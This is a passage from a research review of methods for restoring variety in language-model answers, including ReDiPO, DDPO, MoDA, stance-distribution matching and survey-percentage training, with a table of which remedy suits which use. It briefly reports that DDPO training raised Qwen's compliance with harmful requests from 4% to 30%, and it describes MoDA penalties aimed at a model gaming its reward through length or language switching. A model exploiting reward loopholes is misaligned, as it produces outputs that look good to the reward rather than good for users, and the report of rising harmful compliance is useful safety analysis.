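The training's effect on other abilities varied by model. Llama followed 68% of checkable instructions afterward, down from 74%. Qwen's score for conversation fell from 7.5 to 7.0 out of 10, while Olmo's scores did not fall on either test. All three models complied with slightly fewer harmful requests than before, though these differences could be due to chance. The training needed little computing, at most about five hours per run on one graphics processor.

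Matching answers for quality seems important. Samuel and colleagues trained Qwen on creative writing prompts with ReDiPO and with DDPO, which gives extra weight to preferred answers that are unusual. DDPO produced more distinct answers (6.8 compared with 5.9), but it also raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with from 4% to 30%. ReDiPO raised it to 8%, so its safety may depend on the training prompts too.

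ReDiPO can still lose unusual ideas. In a small human check, the aligned model's rewrites kept the subject at least partly in 93% of cases for Olmo but only 70% for Qwen. On contested questions, the quality filter may also remove unusual arguments, since reward models tend to score common ones higher. The method also favours unusual answers regardless of how many people would give them, so it could make a rare view far too common in a simulated survey.

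### Rewarding quality and difference together

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a method that adds diversity to the reward in reinforcement learning. During training, the model answers each request six times, each time with a different label in the system prompt, such as "You are role 3". The labels have no meaning at first. The model has to learn a different way of answering under each one, because every answer earns

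reward = quality + distance to the most similar of the other five answers − penalties

and the distance counts only if the answer is good enough. A single eccentric answer can't earn this bonus for five that are alike, because each answer is compared with its own closest neighbour.

Each request has its own quality threshold, set somewhat above the lowest score that a reward model gives to five answers from the original model. Without this threshold, the model being trained could earn a high reward by writing something strange or irrelevant. The penalties discourage other ways of raising the reward, such as writing at excessive length, switching to another language or mentioning the role itself.

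After this training, Qwen3 8B named 40 shades of blue in 100 answers, up from 18. A prompting method that has the model invent a random string and use it to choose an answer produced only 16 shades. On four open-ended benchmarks, diversity of meaning rose by 156%. Average accuracy on seven tests of general ability rose by about 10 percentage points, probably in part because the training also rewarded quality.

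MoDA's most useful feature is that users can turn the variety off. Without a role label, the model answers in its standard way, so the added variety doesn't affect a question such as when Albert Einstein was born. The developer must train the model using reinforcement learning with a reward model, which took four graphics processors for this fairly small model. Users who want the full range of answers have to run a request under several roles.

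MoDA's roles don't represent groups of people. If a model expresses one view under five roles and another under the sixth, weighting the roles equally gives a split of 83% to 17%, whatever the public thinks. MoDA is therefore better suited to collecting ideas or training data than to estimating public opinion.

### Setting the shares of views

Dierking and colleagues propose a method that controls the shares directly. A developer chooses a target q, which says how often each view should appear, and training maximises the usual reward while keeping the model's mix of views close to q. A second penalty, with weight w, grows as the two mixes move apart. With β as the usual KL penalty weight, the share of view s at the optimum is

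p(s) ∝ p₀(s)^(1−a) × q(s)^a, where a = w / (w + β)

and p₀(s) is the share that ordinary preference training would produce. A larger w moves the mix closer to the target.

In the earlier example, 55% of raters preferred view A, and preference training with β = 0.1 made A appear in 88% of answers. If a developer set a target of 55% for A, it would appear in 75% of answers with w = 0.1 and in 59% with w = 0.9. The target would also keep view B in the answers under much stronger pressure for reward. With w = 1, A's share would approach 60% as β fell to zero, compared with 100% without the target.

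The method changes only how often each view appears. Within a view, the answers have the same relative probabilities as after ordinary preference training. A model could therefore express B in a fair share of its answers (45%) but make the same argument for it every time, which would hide the disagreements among people who hold B.

To make the method practical, Dierking and colleagues use one AI judge to decide which prompts involve the value in question and another to rate the model's position in each answer from 1 to 7. They then pool the ratings from all relevant prompts and compare them with the target. In two preliminary runs, they trained a Llama 3 model to favour one side of one cultural value and to keep a balanced mix on another.

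| Value with a target | Divergence from target before | After | Reward's favoured side on the other value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to hierarchy | 0.58 | 0.24 | 43% → 97% of default answers |
| Individualism | 1.12 | 0.67 | 82% → 91% of default answers |

The mix of answers moved towards the target in both runs but did not reach it. For individualism, the improvement came mostly from fewer neutral answers. It was smaller than for hierarchy because the reward on the other value pulled many answers in a conflicting direction. The other value had no target, and the model's answers on it became more one-sided, as usual. Developers would therefore have to identify in advance every value that needs protection.

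Pooling the ratings creates a further problem for simulated surveys. A model could meet a 50/50 target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest, so repeating any one question would produce the same view every time. Dierking and colleagues think a pooled target is arguably more natural for a deployed assistant, but a survey needs the right mix of views on each question.

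Jo's method works on individual questions. Instead of training on one correct answer, the model learns from the percentages in a real survey. On one Pew question about spending more on education, 53.8% of people called it a top priority, 34.0% important but not top, 8.2% a lower priority and 3.9% something that should not be done. With P as the human share of each answer and Q as the model's probability, training minimises

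−Σ P log Q

This is smallest when Q equals P, so the model gains nothing by giving the majority answer too often.

Training the model on 70% of the 1,506 questions reduced its average distance from human answers to 0.13 on questions it had not seen, down from 0.22. This was better than the best single temperature. Unlike temperature, training can also change which answers are most likely. Results on new topics depended on how closely those topics were related to the training topics, so training on political questions may not fix answers about religion.

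Variety was harder to restore in open-ended answers. Jo also trained the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books. Before training, the model gave none of the human answers for about 30% of the questions. After training, it gave none for about 20% of unseen questions. This version also lost some creative ability, and Jo describes how such training affects subjects it doesn't cover as unpredictable and unstable. The experiments used a model with only one billion parameters, so the side effects might be smaller or different in a large one.

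Even a perfect fit would provide only the right percentages for each question, not realistic combinations of opinions.

### More variety, but of what kind?

In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) examined what the extra variety consists of. They had six models write maths problems for 20 units of a school curriculum and comments on students' essays. They compared these with 1,477 problems from the published curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers. They measured similarity and also sorted the problems by what a student has to do, such as compute a value, match equations to graphs or explain a mistake in someone's reasoning.

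With an ordinary prompt, 81% of the models' problems asked for a computation, compared with 49% of the human ones. Tan and colleagues then tried Verbalized Sampling and a second prompt that asked for 20 responses representing "diverse instructional values". These prompts reduced the share of computation problems to 64%, closing about half of the gap. But problems that ask students to analyse reasoning or connect representations remained almost absent.

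The similarity scores looked much better. With Verbalized Sampling, Gemini 3.5 Flash's maths problems had an average similarity of 0.342, almost the same as the human figure of 0.347. But part of the improvement across models came from changes to names and numbers, which hardly affect what a student learns. When the researchers replaced these with placeholders, 25% to 51% of the leading models' reduction in word overlap disappeared.

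Essay comments showed a similar pattern. Teachers asked for mechanical corrections in 48% of their comments, and the models did so in 73%. The special prompts reduced the models' figure by only 9%. Comments that asked students to interpret their ideas used a wider vocabulary but still made up less than 5% of the total.

Training on human examples didn't solve this either. Tan and colleagues trained two small models on about half of the curriculum units and writing assignments and tested them on the rest. Both SFT and DPO made the output less similar, but 96% of the maths problems still required students to compute something or construct an object such as a graph. Quality often fell too. After DPO, only 76% of Llama's problems were solvable, and after SFT, only 75% of the essay comments were acceptable. SFT also made the models more likely to write questions, not always for a good reason,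 and to reuse phrases such as "Why is this relevant?"

In principle, supervised fine-tuning should reproduce the mix of its examples, so its failure to do so may partly reflect small models and limited data. Still, Tan and colleagues show that a model's output can become more varied by every standard measure while some kinds of content remain missing.

A better test is to list the categories that matter and count them, as Tan and colleagues did with types of problem. Users can then request the missing categories by name. This won't help with a view or type of task that nobody thought to list.

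### Which remedy suits which use?

Training data mostly needs a wide range of usable texts, a simulated survey needs the right share of each answer to every question, and a reader who wants to understand a debate needs to see the minority views. The table applies the evidence to these three uses. Where researchers have not tested a remedy for a use, the entry is a judgement based on how the method works.

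| Remedy | Who can use it | Training data | Simulated surveys | Minority viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Users, if the model allows it | Some extra variety, but more errors | More spread, but often the wrong shares | Rare views appear slightly more often |
| Verbalized Sampling | Any user | Good choice; improved students' maths accuracy | Useful for rough estimates of shares, which need checking against people | Shows several views at once but may miss the rarest |
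| Prompts for originality | Any user | Useful for creative text if someone checks the quality | Unsuitable, because they discourage common answers | May reveal unusual views without showing how common they are |
| ReDiPO | Developers and users who can train an open model | Promising for open-ended tasks | Unsuitable alone, because it favours rare answers whatever their share | Promising but untested on opinions |
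| MoDA | Developers | Promising where each request needs many good answers | Unsuitable alone, because roles don't match population groups | Could offer several views, but the quality filter may remove some |
| Stance-distribution matching (Dierking and colleagues) | Developers | Could keep chosen views in generated opinions | Needs a separate target for each question | Protects the views a developer lists, but not variety within them |
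| Training on survey percentages (Jo) | Anyone with survey data and a model they can train | Risky for creative text | Best suited to totals on related questions; statistical correction with a human sample is safer for published results | Keeps views that surveys record at roughly the right share |
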